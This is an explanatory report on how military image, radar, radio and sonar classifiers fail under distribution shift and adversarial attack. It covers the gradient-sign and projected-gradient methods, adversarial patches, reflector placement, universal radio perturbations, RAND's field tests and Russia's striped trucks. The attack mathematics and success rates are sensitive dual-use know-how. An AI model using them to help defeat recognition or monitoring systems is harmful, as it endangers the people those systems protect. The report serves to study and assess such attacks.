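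### Why confidence stays high

Simpson worried less about the program's low accuracy than about its being "confidently wrong". That combination follows from the way most classifiers calculate confidence. The model first gives each class a raw score. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into percentages:

confidence in "tank" = e^(tank score) ÷ (e^(tank score) + e^(truck score) + e^(bus score))

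Here e is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose a clear picture of a tank gets raw scores of 6 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for bus. The formula gives 98 per cent confidence in "tank". Now suppose a snow-covered mound gets 3, −1 and −2. The evidence for every class is weaker, but softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, and these are the same. The formula therefore gives 98 per cent confidence that the mound is a tank. The percentages must add up to 100 across the classes the developers chose, so a classifier without a "none of these" option has to divide all its confidence among tanks, trucks and buses.

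A model's confidence doesn't necessarily fall as inputs become less like its training data. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that in a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100 per cent as an input moves ever further from the training data in almost any direction. Real photographs aren't that extreme, so the proof can't predict what happens in a snowstorm. But it shows that a high confidence score can't be taken as a sign that the input resembles the training data.

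This makes the confidence threshold a less reliable safeguard. If the program's individual scores were close to the average Simpson gave, a threshold of 0.8 would have let most of its wrong answers through.

### Larger models and quicker retraining

One possible remedy is pretraining, in which a model learns from a large and varied collection of data before developers adapt it to a narrower task. Early results with photographs were promising. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP, trained on captioned pictures from the internet, lost much less accuracy than earlier models when researchers replaced ordinary photographs with sketches and other unusual images.

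In recent tests by Liu and colleagues, SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, had the best score under familiar conditions, 96.4 per cent, and coped best with a change of frequency band. In new scenes it scored 19.5 per cent, and even the best network in those scenes, which also learned to outline the vehicle, reached only 33.6 per cent. Shaya found that SARATR-X relied on the background even more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. The two had almost the same scores on whole images, but with the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X was four to six points more accurate. SARATR-X was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of radar images, which may have taught it a lot about terrain, but Shaya hasn't tested that explanation.

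So pretraining seems to help when the radar's settings change, but to do little when the ground or the angle changes. This conclusion rests largely on one radar model. Models for ordinary cameras, which can learn from far more images, may do better.

Retraining on images from the new conditions is the more direct fix, and even a few images can help a lot. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so going from 100 images to 200 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. They also trained models on ATRNet-STAR and then adapted them to other collections using five images per class. These models did better on vehicles and aircraft than models first trained on ordinary photographs, but there was little improvement on ships.

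Quick retraining can make a model worse at recognising vehicles an army hasn't met, because the army will have new images only of those it has. Shaya simulated this by training a network on images of 30 vehicle types from both an old and a new angle, and of another ten types from the old angle only. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the network's accuracy on those ten types from the new angle was 9 per cent, compared with 22 per cent when it had been given no images of any type from that angle. It labelled almost 90 per cent of the ten types' images as one of the other 30 types, apparently because it had learned that anything seen from the new angle must be one of them. Its accuracy on the 30 types was 69 per cent, so a user who tested it only on those would have thought the retraining had worked. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, but the experiment didn't measure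 confidence.

Shaya proposes a safeguard that doesn't depend on the confidence score. The aircraft records the angle of its radar, so software can compare it with the angles in the training images for each vehicle type and send the case to an analyst when the gap is large. The rule can't catch a change in the vehicle itself, such as a new net or a missing side skirt, because the aircraft has no record of that change.

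## How are inputs designed to fool cameras, radar, sonar and radio receivers?

Snow, new terrain and unfamiliar angles make models fail by chance, but an attacker with a copy of a model can also cause failures deliberately, using much the same mathematics that trained the model to compute a change to its input. The change may be a printed pattern, a few metal reflectors around a tank or a faint radio signal. The calculation is similar in every case, but delivering the change to the enemy's sensor is a different problem for each kind of sensor, and many published attacks don't include that step.

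### Why tiny changes add up

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called weights, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the correct labels. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published the basic recipe, the fast gradient sign method, in 2014:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a picture, and x′ is the altered one. L is the loss for the correct label. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function reduces each of those rates to its direction, +1 or −1, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker allows to any pixel. The attack makes each pixel brighter or darker by ε, whichever would raise the loss.

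A linear model shows why such small changes matter. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score for "tank" = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

To hide a real tank, the attacker has to lower this score. They therefore reduce every input that has a positive weight and increase every input that has a negative one. Each input then lowers the score by ε times the size of its weight. With 1,000 inputs, an ε of 0.01 and an average weight size of 0.5, the total shift is

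1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5

On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a change of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture. Suppose "tank" originally scored 2 and the only alternative, "not a tank", scored 0. The softmax formula then gives 88 per cent confidence in "tank". After the attack, "tank" scores −3 and confidence in it falls to 5 per cent.

Random noise of the same strength changes the score very little, because some of the changes to the input raise the score and others lower it. If every weight in the example has a size of 0.5, noise typically shifts the score by about 0.16, roughly a thirtieth of the shift the computed change produces. A model can therefore work well on grainy pictures and still fail on an altered picture that looks clean.

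Most modern networks behave almost linearly when the input changes only a little, but the gradient still shifts as the input moves. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, therefore takes many small steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling back any pixel that has moved by more than ε. In *SRAW-Attack*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on eight networks trained on the MSTAR radar images. The single step fooled the networks on 70 per cent of the images they had classified correctly, and the repeated steps on 73 per cent. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can use the same methods to reduce the loss for that answer instead.

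### Patches that work from many angles

With an adversarial patch, the attacker changes only one area, such as a panel on a vehicle's roof, but can change it as much as they like. This avoids two problems a tank crew would face if they tried to slightly alter every pixel in an enemy drone's picture. They don't control the road or the trees, and a difference of three brightness steps would disappear when a cloud passed over.

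The patch also has to work in pictures that nobody has taken yet. Designers therefore look for the patch that causes the highest loss on average over many conditions:

maximise over δ: the average, over x and t, of L( f( A(δ, x, t) ), y )

In this formula, δ is the patch, x is a picture from a collection, and t is a randomly chosen set of conditions, such as angle, distance and lighting. A pastes the patch into the picture under those conditions, f is the model, and y is the correct answer. The computer pastes the current patch into a batch of pictures, calculates the gradient for each, adjusts the patch in the direction that raises the average loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Engineers call this technique expectation over transformation. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) used it with random cropping, rotation and brightness changes in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation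 Patch against SAR Object Detection*.

Averaging favours patches that raise the loss moderately from every angle. If one patch raises the loss by 20 from a single angle and has no effect from nine others, while a second raises it by 3 from all ten, the averages are 2 and 3, so the computer chooses the second. But if the loss has to rise by 4 before the model changes its answer, the second patch never works, while the first works from one angle in ten. Designers accept this flaw because a patch either succeeds or fails, so the computer couldn't use a count of successes to judge how close a failed patch came to working.

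A patch can suffer from distribution shift too. One optimised for clear weather and views from 50 to 200 metres may not work in fog or at 500 metres. Printers also can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and cameras blur fine detail. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on sonar images, describes an earlier patch method that fooled object detectors digitally and in the real world. That method penalised colours that don't print well and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Each penalty rules out some patches that would have worked better on a screen.

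### Fooling a model the attacker has never had

All these calculations need the gradient, which depends on the model's weights. An attacker without the enemy's model has to use the gradient of a substitute model, and the resulting attack may not work on the real one.

The linear example shows why this can work. When two models have learned the same task from similar data, the same changes will often make something look less like a tank to both. Suppose the substitute's weights have the same sign as the enemy's for 750 of the 1,000 inputs. Then 750 changes lower the real score and 250 raise it, so the attack shifts the score by 2.5, half the shift possible with the enemy's own weights. The tank's score still falls from 2 to −0.5, which is enough to change the answer. If the signs matched for only half the inputs, the attack would do no better than random noise.

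Attacks on real networks transfer unevenly from one network to another. Lemeire and colleagues designed attacks against each of five radar classifiers and tried them on the other four. Attacks designed for a small network called AConvNet fooled another, AlexNet, 76.9 per cent of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Attacks designed for the other networks were generally less effective on networks they weren't designed for, and one network, MobileNetV2, resisted all the attacks best.

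Those tests favored the attacker because all five networks had been trained on MSTAR. An army can photograph its own tanks freely, but it doesn't know which images of them the enemy has or which sensors took them. Lemeire and colleagues warn that differences in the training data may weaken transfer. A success rate against an "unknown" model therefore means little until we know whether the network's design, its training data or both were unknown.

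### Reflectors and false echoes

A printed patch does not work against synthetic aperture radar (SAR). Paint changes how a surface reflects visible light, whose waves are less than a thousandth of a millimetre long, but an ordinary coat is too thin to affect the waves of an imaging radar, which are typically centimetres long. The radar echo depends mainly on an object's shape, its angle and how well its material conducts electricity. Some special coatings absorb radar waves because of their thickness and electrical properties. To create a pattern in a radar image, an attacker has to either add objects that reflect radar or transmit a signal that the radar processes as an echo.

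The usual object for fooling imaging radar is a corner reflector, made of three metal plates at right angles. A wave that enters it bounces from plate to plate and returns the way it came, so a small reflector makes a bright point in the image. It needs no power and transmits nothing. It also doesn't have to be subtle, because people find radar images hard to read and armies rely heavily on software to interpret them.

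Earlier designs relied on the attacker knowing where the radar would be and pointing the reflectors at it. Lemeire and colleagues removed that requirement in SAIPAS, a method for arranging reflectors on and around a vehicle. Each reflector returns a strong echo over about a quarter of the compass, so four can cover the full circle. The computer calculates the echo from a proposed arrangement, processes it as a radar would, and adds the resulting bright points to real MSTAR images of the vehicle. It then measures the classifier's average loss over many viewing directions. As with a printed patch, the aim is to maximize this loss, but the attacker controls only 13 numbers, for the positions and angles of four reflectors, instead of thousands of pixels. A search program that imitates natural selection keeps the arrangements with the highest loss and combines them.

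| Arrangement | Images on which AConvNet changed its correct answer |
|---|---|
| Four reflectors, random positions | 7.4% |
| Three reflectors, optimised | 40.7% |
| Four reflectors, optimised | 69.1% |
| Eight reflectors, optimised | 82.2% |
| One reflector, radar's direction known to within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| One reflector, radar's direction known exactly | up to 99.2% |

The first and third rows show that four bright points in random places barely affected a classifier that was otherwise 99.6 per cent accurate, so the attack depends on where the reflectors stand. This makes it hard to use in practice, because the crew would have to place and point each reflector precisely, and start again whenever the vehicle moved relative to its surroundings. Some of the computed positions might also block a hatch or a sensor.

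The 69.1 per cent result also assumes that the attacker has the classifier and knows the radar's technical specifications. The radar's direction was unknown, but mainly in compass bearing, because MSTAR's images of seven of the ten vehicles come from only two nearly identical angles, with the radar pointing 15 or 17 degrees below the horizon. Any wrong label counts as a success, even if the classifier calls a T-72 tank a T-62 and an enemy hunting tanks would fire at either. The test doesn't cover the earlier step of detection, where extra bright points might make a vehicle easier to find.

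All of this was simulated. The model of a single reflector is based on earlier work that agreed well with measurements, but the simulation ignores waves that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, and cases where the vehicle blocks a reflector from view. Lemeire and colleagues write that nobody has yet published an end-to-end test of any such attack with an airborne radar.

An attacker could also weaken the radar echo. The attenuation patch that Zhang and colleagues published in April 2026 darkens the part of a radar image that contains a ship. They tested it against a widely used detector called YOLOv5, on 100 images from the SAR-Ship-Dataset, which contains almost 40,000 ships. The detector's overall score fell from about 97 out of 100 to 37. The share of ships it missed rose from 4 to 41 per cent, and false alarms increased from one in every 23 images to about one per image. The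 extra false alarms might alert an analyst. The patch also worked on other YOLO detectors, but they belong to the same family, so this is a weak test of whether it would work on other kinds of detector.

The attenuation patch did much better than three older kinds of patch, but the researchers placed their own patch directly on the ship and the others at random. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from dimming the ship and how much from better placement.

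The experiment was done entirely on image files. The researchers envisage doing the same at sea with a jammer whose signal would partly cancel the ship's echo. Two waves cancel only when the peaks of one meet the troughs of the other. An error of half a wavelength, a few centimetres at most for this kind of radar, would make the ship look brighter. A moving radar collects many echoes for each image, so the jammer would have to match them repeatedly.

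The warping attack in *SRAW-Attack*, from January 2026, is further from practical use. It bends the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber and pulled at nine points. The researchers let the ground bend more than the vehicle because radar classifiers rely heavily on the background. The attack made the eight classifiers change their correct answers on 78.6 per cent of MSTAR images, about six percentage points more than the repeated-step method did. It needed full access to each classifier. It also has no obvious physical equivalent, because the ground itself can't be stretched, although the researchers suggest that a jammer sending false echoes might one day imitate the effect.

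### Radio signals

Armies want software that can identify how an intercepted radio signal carries its information and which transmitter sent it. The first task, called modulation recognition, helps an eavesdropper decode the signal or a jammer disrupt it. The second, called radio fingerprinting, relies on tiny manufacturing differences in each transmitter's parts, and in principle could distinguish a headquarters' radio from another of the same model.

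An attacker can try to fool either kind of software by transmitting a faint extra signal. Roughly speaking, the receiver picks up

sender's signal, altered by its path + attacker's signal, altered by a different path + noise

Each path, or channel, weakens a signal, delays it and adds reflections from buildings and hills, which can ruin a computed pattern. If the path shifts the attacker's wave by half a cycle, every plus in the pattern becomes a minus, and every minus a plus. In the linear example, the score would then rise by 5 instead of falling by 5, making the software more confident in the right answer. If the pattern arrives slightly early or late, its pluses and minuses line up with the wrong weights, and it may have no more effect than random noise.

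Attackers are also limited by power, because in open space a signal's power falls with the square of the distance. Suppose an attack signal needs to arrive at the receiver with only 1 per cent of the power of the sender's signal. If the attacker is ten times farther away than the sender, their signal weakens a hundred times more on the way, so they have to transmit with as much power as the sender. Increasing the power further turns the attack into ordinary jamming, which is easier to notice and doesn't need a model of the enemy's software.

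Attackers also have little time. The methods that work best on a single input need that input first, and a radio message may be over before the attacker has computed anything. An attacker can instead use a universal perturbation, a single pattern computed in advance that fools a model on most inputs.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested these ideas on signals from ten commercial transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio standard for sensors and other small devices. When the attacker had full knowledge of a network, the single-step attack made it misidentify the sender of 87.2 per cent of messages, and repeated steps raised this to 96.2 per cent. Attacks meant to impersonate a chosen device made up to 98.9 per cent of messages appear to come from it. A universal pattern, designed with a substitute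 model and other transmitters, still made the network misidentify 81.7 per cent of messages when it was used later and without advance knowledge of the message. Guessing among ten devices would be wrong 90 per cent of the time, so the network had lost most of its ability to tell them apart.

The signals were real, but the researchers added the pattern on a computer after the signals had been received and processed. They describe this as a worst case for the defender. An enemy transmitter would also have to send the pattern through the air so that it arrived at the right strength and time.

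Roman Sandler and colleagues reported in 2022 that patterns computed in advance fooled a modulation-recognition classifier across a real radio link between software-defined radios. The patterns could come from the communicating device or from a separate transmitter. This is stronger evidence than anything published on synthetic aperture radar (SAR), but a link between cooperating test radios is far easier to attack than one on a battlefield, where there are many other transmitters and the attacker may not know which receiver is listening.

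The sender of a radio signal may be the most practical attacker. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) describes a transmitter that alters its own signal to hide its modulation from an eavesdropper's classifier. The signal and the alteration leave the same antenna together, so they follow the same path and need no synchronising. But the eavesdropper's receiver filters out anything outside the signal's frequency band, so the alteration has to stay inside the band. There it can also make the message harder for friendly receivers to decode.

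### Sound in water and air

Navies identify ships by the noise of their engines and propellers. Software for this task usually turns the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. Methods that fool image classifiers therefore work on this software with little change.

*Adversarial Attacks in Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition with Deep Learning Models* (2023), by researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, was the first study of such attacks, according to its authors. The researchers attacked several leading networks on two sets of real underwater recordings. When they used repeated steps and the stronger perturbations, accuracy fell by about 70 per cent on both sets. They had full access to the networks and changed the spectrograms directly, rather than playing adversarial sounds into the water.

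Changing sound at sea is much harder than changing a spectrogram on a computer. A computer can darken one part of a spectrogram as easily as it brightens another. A ship's loudspeaker can easily add sound, but to remove sound it has to cancel the ship's own noise at a listening device whose position the crew may not know. Sound at sea also bends with temperature and reflects off the surface and the seabed, so it changes before it reaches the listening device. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) notes that realistic attack examples for underwater sound are hard to produce, even for developers who want to train their models on them. Natural sounds can also fool software, which can mistake the clicks of dolphins and whales for machinery.

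Active sonar sends out its own pulses and builds an image from the echoes, so it is more like radar. *ROSAR* found surprisingly little research on attacks against detectors that use these images. *Sonar-based Deep Learning in Underwater Robotics* (2024) describes one exception, an attack that alters the images using a model of how rough surfaces scatter sound. This makes the altered images more physically plausible, but an attacker would still have to work out what to put on the seabed to produce them.

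Tests of attacks played through the air have become more realistic. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025), researchers attacked software that removes background noise from speech. They simulated a loudspeaker attack by applying a room's echoes to both the voice and the added sound. When they designed one sound to work on many sentences, they kept the room and the background noise the same, which they acknowledge is the best case for the attacker. *Phonemic Adversarial Attack Against Audio Recognition in Physical World* (2025) reports attacks on audio recognition in physical devices, with an average improvement of 38 per cent over earlier methods.

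The evidence on military uses of sound in air is thinner. In *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Drone Localization* (2025), attacks on software that works out a drone's position from sound increased its error by up to 37 per cent. The test used a two-dimensional setting with simple background noise and one stationary source of interference. A network such as Ukraine's Zvook has microphones in many places, so a sound that misleads one will reach the others at a different strength and time.

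### What each attack requires

| Sensor | What the attacker must change | What the attacker must know | How far researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The pattern on part of the object | The model or a good substitute, and the likely angles, distances and lighting | Digitally and physically, with printed patches |
| SAR, with reflectors | The echo, by adding bright points on and around the vehicle | The model or a substitute, and the radar's specifications | In simulation, using real radar images |
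| SAR, with the attenuation patch | The strength of the ship's echo | The model or a related one, and, for real jamming, the radar's signal and position | Digitally |
| SAR, with warping | The geometry of the whole image | The model | Digitally |
| Radio receiver | The waveform that reaches the receiver | The type of signal and the model or a substitute, plus enough about path and timing for the pattern to survive | Digitally for fingerprinting, physically for modulation recognition |
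| Underwater listening device | The sound's energy at each pitch and moment | The model | Digitally, using real recordings |
| Microphone for speech | The sound that reaches the microphone | The model or a substitute, and the acoustics of the room | In simulation and physically |

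## Do laboratory attacks work on the battlefield?

Computed attacks lose much of their strength outside the laboratory, at least when they are meant to hide something. The most detailed sceptical case comes from RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

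In one scenario, an army searches for a single valuable enemy vehicle with cameras, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted radio traffic. The scenario excludes attacks in which the enemy breaks into the army's network and edits the pictures, because an intruder with that access could do far more damage in other ways. The enemy therefore has to change something physical.

### A Jeep in the desert

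The RAND team first measured how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a small network to sort tiny pictures into ten everyday classes, such as cars and dogs, and it was right 73 per cent of the time. A single-step attack cut that to 8 per cent when the attacker had the network itself, and to 18 per cent when the attacker had neither its design nor its training data. The difference was only ten percentage points, which weakens RAND's own claim that such attacks are hard partly because they require so much knowledge. But the attacker could change every pixel, and the substitute model used to design the attack without access to the network had been trained on very similar pictures.

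The team then tested whether a printed pattern would work outdoors. They drove a Jeep through high desert and dense foliage, with patches on the vehicle and on the ground along its route, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They then ran three detectors on the video, having designed the patches with full knowledge of those detectors.

Patches pasted digitally into pictures cut detection to nearly zero in all three detectors. On the real Jeep, the patches had an effect only up to about 100 feet, because the camera could not make out the patterns clearly from higher up. In example frames from 100 feet, two of the detectors split the Jeep into two objects rather than missing it.

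The two tests differed in more than printing. The digital patches were added to pictures from the collections the detectors were trained on, but the Jeep was new to them, and two of the detectors had been trained on satellite pictures of built-up areas. One of these often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. RAND gives no detection rate for the printed patches, so we can't tell how much of their effect survived at low altitude.

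For long-range surveillance, the team estimates that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field, which is too large for anything that moves. This probably overstates the problem, because a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, and a longer lens enlarges the patch along with the vehicle. A camera that can recognise a truck from ten kilometres may also pick up a coarse pattern on its roof. Still, the attacker can't choose the enemy's lens or altitude, so they can't know how large the patch will appear.

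In another outdoor test in 2022, the attack was more successful. Andrew Du and colleagues at the University of Adelaide placed printed patches on and beside real cars and found that the patches substantially reduced the performance of a detector viewing the cars from above. But neither study shows that one patch would work across the heights, angles and weather of a military campaign.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

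RAND adds an argument that would apply even to an excellent patch. Suppose a patch hides a moving vehicle in 99 per cent of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle in

30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames a second

or once every 3.3 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues at RAND consider that enough for good software to track the vehicle. The 99 per cent is hypothetical, and a note explains that the calculation assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a miss in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next more likely.

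That assumption is probably wrong, because successive frames show nearly the same truck from nearly the same angle, so a patch that works in one will usually work in the next. RAND's own finding that the patches' effectiveness depended on altitude also suggests this, since a drone's altitude barely changes in the thirtieth of a second between frames.

Correlation changes how the detections are spread over time, but the average is still 30 in every 100 seconds. If the errors are independent, a drone that watches for ten seconds has a 95 per cent chance of at least one detection. If all 30 detections come in a single one-second burst, perhaps as the truck turns a corner, the chance falls to about 11 per cent.

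A detection in a single frame also helps the searcher only if the software acts on it. Many trackers wait for several detections in quick succession, because a lone one is often a false alarm. If errors were independent from frame to frame, two detections in a row would occur only about once every five and a half minutes. Correlated errors help the searcher here because they group detections into bursts, and a tracker would readily accept a burst of 30.

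RAND's argument is therefore convincing for a surveillance aircraft that circles for hours and sees the vehicle from many angles, but much weaker for an attack drone that flies along a road once.

### Radar reflectors and distorted speech

The RAND team's radar test covered detection as well as classification. They used larger radar scenes with vehicles from the MSTAR collection pasted into them, and a detector had to find each vehicle and name its type. Its score, from 0 to 100, combined both tasks:

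| Condition | Detector's score |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
| A simulated reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32 |
| Simulated reflectors at random places in the scene | 57 |
| A simulated reflector at the centre of each vehicle, after retraining | 56 |

Retraining the detector removed almost all the damage, but the reflectors were in the same central position as before. The result shows that an army can train a detector to overcome a trick it already knows, but not how well that detector would work against a new arrangement of reflectors.

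RAND also argues that reflectors are a poor way to hide anything. Bright points in a radar image usually indicate something man-made, so they may prompt the enemy to send an aircraft with a camera. A jammer that adds false echoes to the image avoids this problem, but it could also hide the vehicle from human analysts, so an army that had one would have little reason to settle for a subtle pattern that fools only software.

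In the speech test, crude methods beat a computed attack. The team used recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers and software that identifies who is talking:

| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate ("slow" attack) | 32% |

The sampling rate is how many times a second a recording measures the sound. Cutting it by even 10 per cent did significant damage, although people couldn't hear the difference.

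The comparison put the computed attack at a disadvantage. Its inventors had designed it to make transcription software write down a different sentence, but RAND tested it on software that identifies speakers. FAKEBOB, an attack designed for speaker-identification software, succeeded 70 to 100 per cent of the time when its developers played it through the air. RAND notes that such tests usually take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker beside the microphone. When the RAND team sent clips over a real radio link, static ruined the transcription of both altered and unaltered clips, so a computed attack would be unnecessary on a link that bad.

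All these tests concern hiding. RAND left decoys for later work, so its scepticism doesn't cover attacks that fill an enemy's system with false targets. RAND's broader point, that cheap and crude methods often beat computed ones, is relevant to what Russian truck crews did in 2026.

### Hornets and zebra stripes

Early that year, Ukrainian units began hunting Russian supply trucks far behind the front with modified Hornets, small US-made attack drones that cost a reported $6,000 each, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Altman (2026), in *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, interviewed an officer of the First Corps Azov, which he says developed the tactic. Each unit takes a section of road and sends drones to hunt along it. The basic Hornet has a range of 50 kilometres, but the units' drones, with modified engines and added satellite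 links, now reach up to 250 kilometres. The officer says the software can find and attack a truck by itself, although his unit's policy is that an operator decides.

The monitoring group Tochnyi counted at least 288 mid-range strikes in March, more than twice the February total, according to Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks*. That count includes strikes by several kinds of drone, on targets such as depots and air defences as well as trucks. For May, Tochnyi located 130 strikes on supply vehicles alone, according to a Telegraph report relayed in *Тактика от 100 години* on the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg.

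Photographs of striped Russian trucks appeared at the end of May. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) reproduces one from a post of 29 May. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes two patterns, one with fairly straight stripes and one with leaf-like swirls. Both cover even the wheels and tyres. The photographs don't show how many trucks Russia has painted.

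Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes a truck look different from the images used to train the drone's classifier. He expects any one design to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted trucks, and Russia could then change the paint, forcing Ukraine to retrain it again.

Targeting software may be especially vulnerable because developers keep it narrow, according to Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy. They do this so that a model trained on military buses doesn't start picking out school buses, but a narrow model is also more likely to fail to recognize an oddly painted truck.

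Ukraine may be able to retrain faster than Humphreys suggests. Developers can add stripes, swirls and random textures to pictures they already have, which teaches a model to rely less on paint. Zebra stripes are also easy to notice. RAND estimates that the time an army needs to notice an attack on its AI varies greatly, but that it then needs days or weeks to develop a fix and hours to install it.

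The War Zone suggests that drones could be retrained to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. But civilians also use the roads behind the front, and Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, warns that a model trained too aggressively on the pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Her comments appear in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article.

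### Thermal cameras and human operators

SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* quotes the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express as saying that thermal cameras don't detect paint patterns. This is mostly right. Dark paint absorbs more sunlight than white paint, so stripes may show up as warm and cool bands on a sunny day, but they won't hide a hot engine. Marijan says that Ukrainian drones reportedly carry both visible-light and thermal cameras. The objection is stronger if the recognition software uses the thermal camera.

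A human operator who is looking can also recognise a striped truck easily, and may even spot it sooner because white stripes stand out against a landscape. According to The War Zone, the paint is probably meant to prevent detection while the drone searches by itself. If one person supervises several Hornets and relies on the software to point out trucks, that person may also miss any truck the software misses. Once the operator has selected a truck, the stripes might help the drone track it, because tracking software follows contrast and texture.

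According to Humphreys's group, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, human operators still fly battlefield drones, but AI will take over more of the work as drones multiply. If so, human eyesight will offer less protection against the paint.

Altman's interview is not evidence that the paint has failed. The Azov officer says that no Russian tactic is effectively protecting the trucks, but he never mentions paint. The countermeasures he describes are nets and men with shotguns, posted every 50 metres along critical roads. A photograph of striped trucks appears in the middle of his answer, but the photograph and its caption are The War Zone's.

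Another officer, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands Ukraine's 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment, said explicitly on 3 June that the stripes "will not prevent us in any way" from burning the trucks, according to United24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures and spoke only five days after the post of 29 May, so this was more a prediction than a result. A Russian military blogger quoted by Modern Ghana, who had less reason to belittle the paint, was just as doubtful that it would work, but he added that only combat experience would show whether it did.

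### Tyres on bombers

Russia had tried another crude disguise in 2023, when satellite pictures showed old tyres on the wings and bodies of Tu-95MS bombers at Engels air base. The War Zone guessed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that compare camera images with a stored picture of the target. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that when an aircraft has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying" it as a plane.

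Some press reports claim more than Moore said. The War Zone treats her remark as confirmation of its guess about Russia's purpose. Libertad Digital goes further and reports that US officials confirmed the tyres had confused Ukrainian cruise missiles. In the remark both outlets rely on, Moore gave an example of how computer vision models behave and didn't mention a Ukrainian missile. Her statement supports the idea that a crude change can defeat recognition software, but it doesn't show that the tyres saved any bombers.

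### Unfamiliar paint and computed patterns

The stripes and tyres make an object unfamiliar, whereas designers compute an adversarial patch against a particular model. Nobody has shown that Russia calculated its stripes this way. Faint random changes barely move a model's score, as the linear example showed, but stripes can cover a whole truck at full contrast and break up the edges of its cab and wheels. The paint could lower the truck's score, but it could also leave the score unchanged or make the truck resemble some other target.

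Unfamiliar paint has practical advantages. The crew doesn't need to steal or imitate the enemy's model. Broad stripes stay visible at distances where a printed patch's fine detail blurs, so RAND's limit of about 100 feet doesn't apply to them. Crews can also vary the design from truck to truck, whereas they would have to copy a computed pattern fairly accurately. The two different patterns in the photographs suggest but don't prove that crews improvised.

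The difference also affects how well retraining works. A model retrained on many random paint schemes may learn to ignore most new ones, but an enemy with a copy of that model can compute a new pattern designed to fool it.

### Data that would show an effect

Videos of burning trucks can't show whether the stripes work, because Ukrainian units publish their hits and a truck the software missed may never appear in a video. The number of trucks destroyed isn't much better evidence, because it also changes with the number of drones, nets and trucks on the road.

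Hornets send video back to their operators, so Ukrainian units may already have the data to test whether stripes make trucks harder for the software to detect. Analysts could mark every truck that a person can see in the recordings, then compare the shares of striped and plain trucks that the software flagged. If the true shares were 50 per cent for striped trucks and 70 per cent for plain ones, analysts would need about 90 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap by the usual statistical standard. Thousands of frames of the same truck couldn't replace separate trucks, because the frames aren't independent.

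The analysts would also have to compare painted and unpainted trucks at similar distances, in similar light and on similar roads. If Russia first painted the trucks that use the most dangerous roads, a simple comparison would be misleading. The Admiralty's 1918 figures on dazzle paint were distorted in a similar way because the painted ships were larger.

An army could run a simpler, controlled trial by filming one truck from fixed heights and angles, with visible-light and thermal cameras, before and after painting it with stripes. Running the same software on both sets of video would show whether the stripes make a difference, and running an updated version would show how long any benefit lasts. Repainting the truck with a computed pattern of the same contrast would show whether the computation adds anything.

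## How well do decoys work against modern targeting?

In Ukraine, decoys have drawn expensive missiles and made Ukrainian air defences waste ammunition, so they still work against modern sensors. The evidence that they fool recognition software is much weaker, because in most documented cases a person looking at a video feed or a radar screen made the mistake.

### Copying a signature

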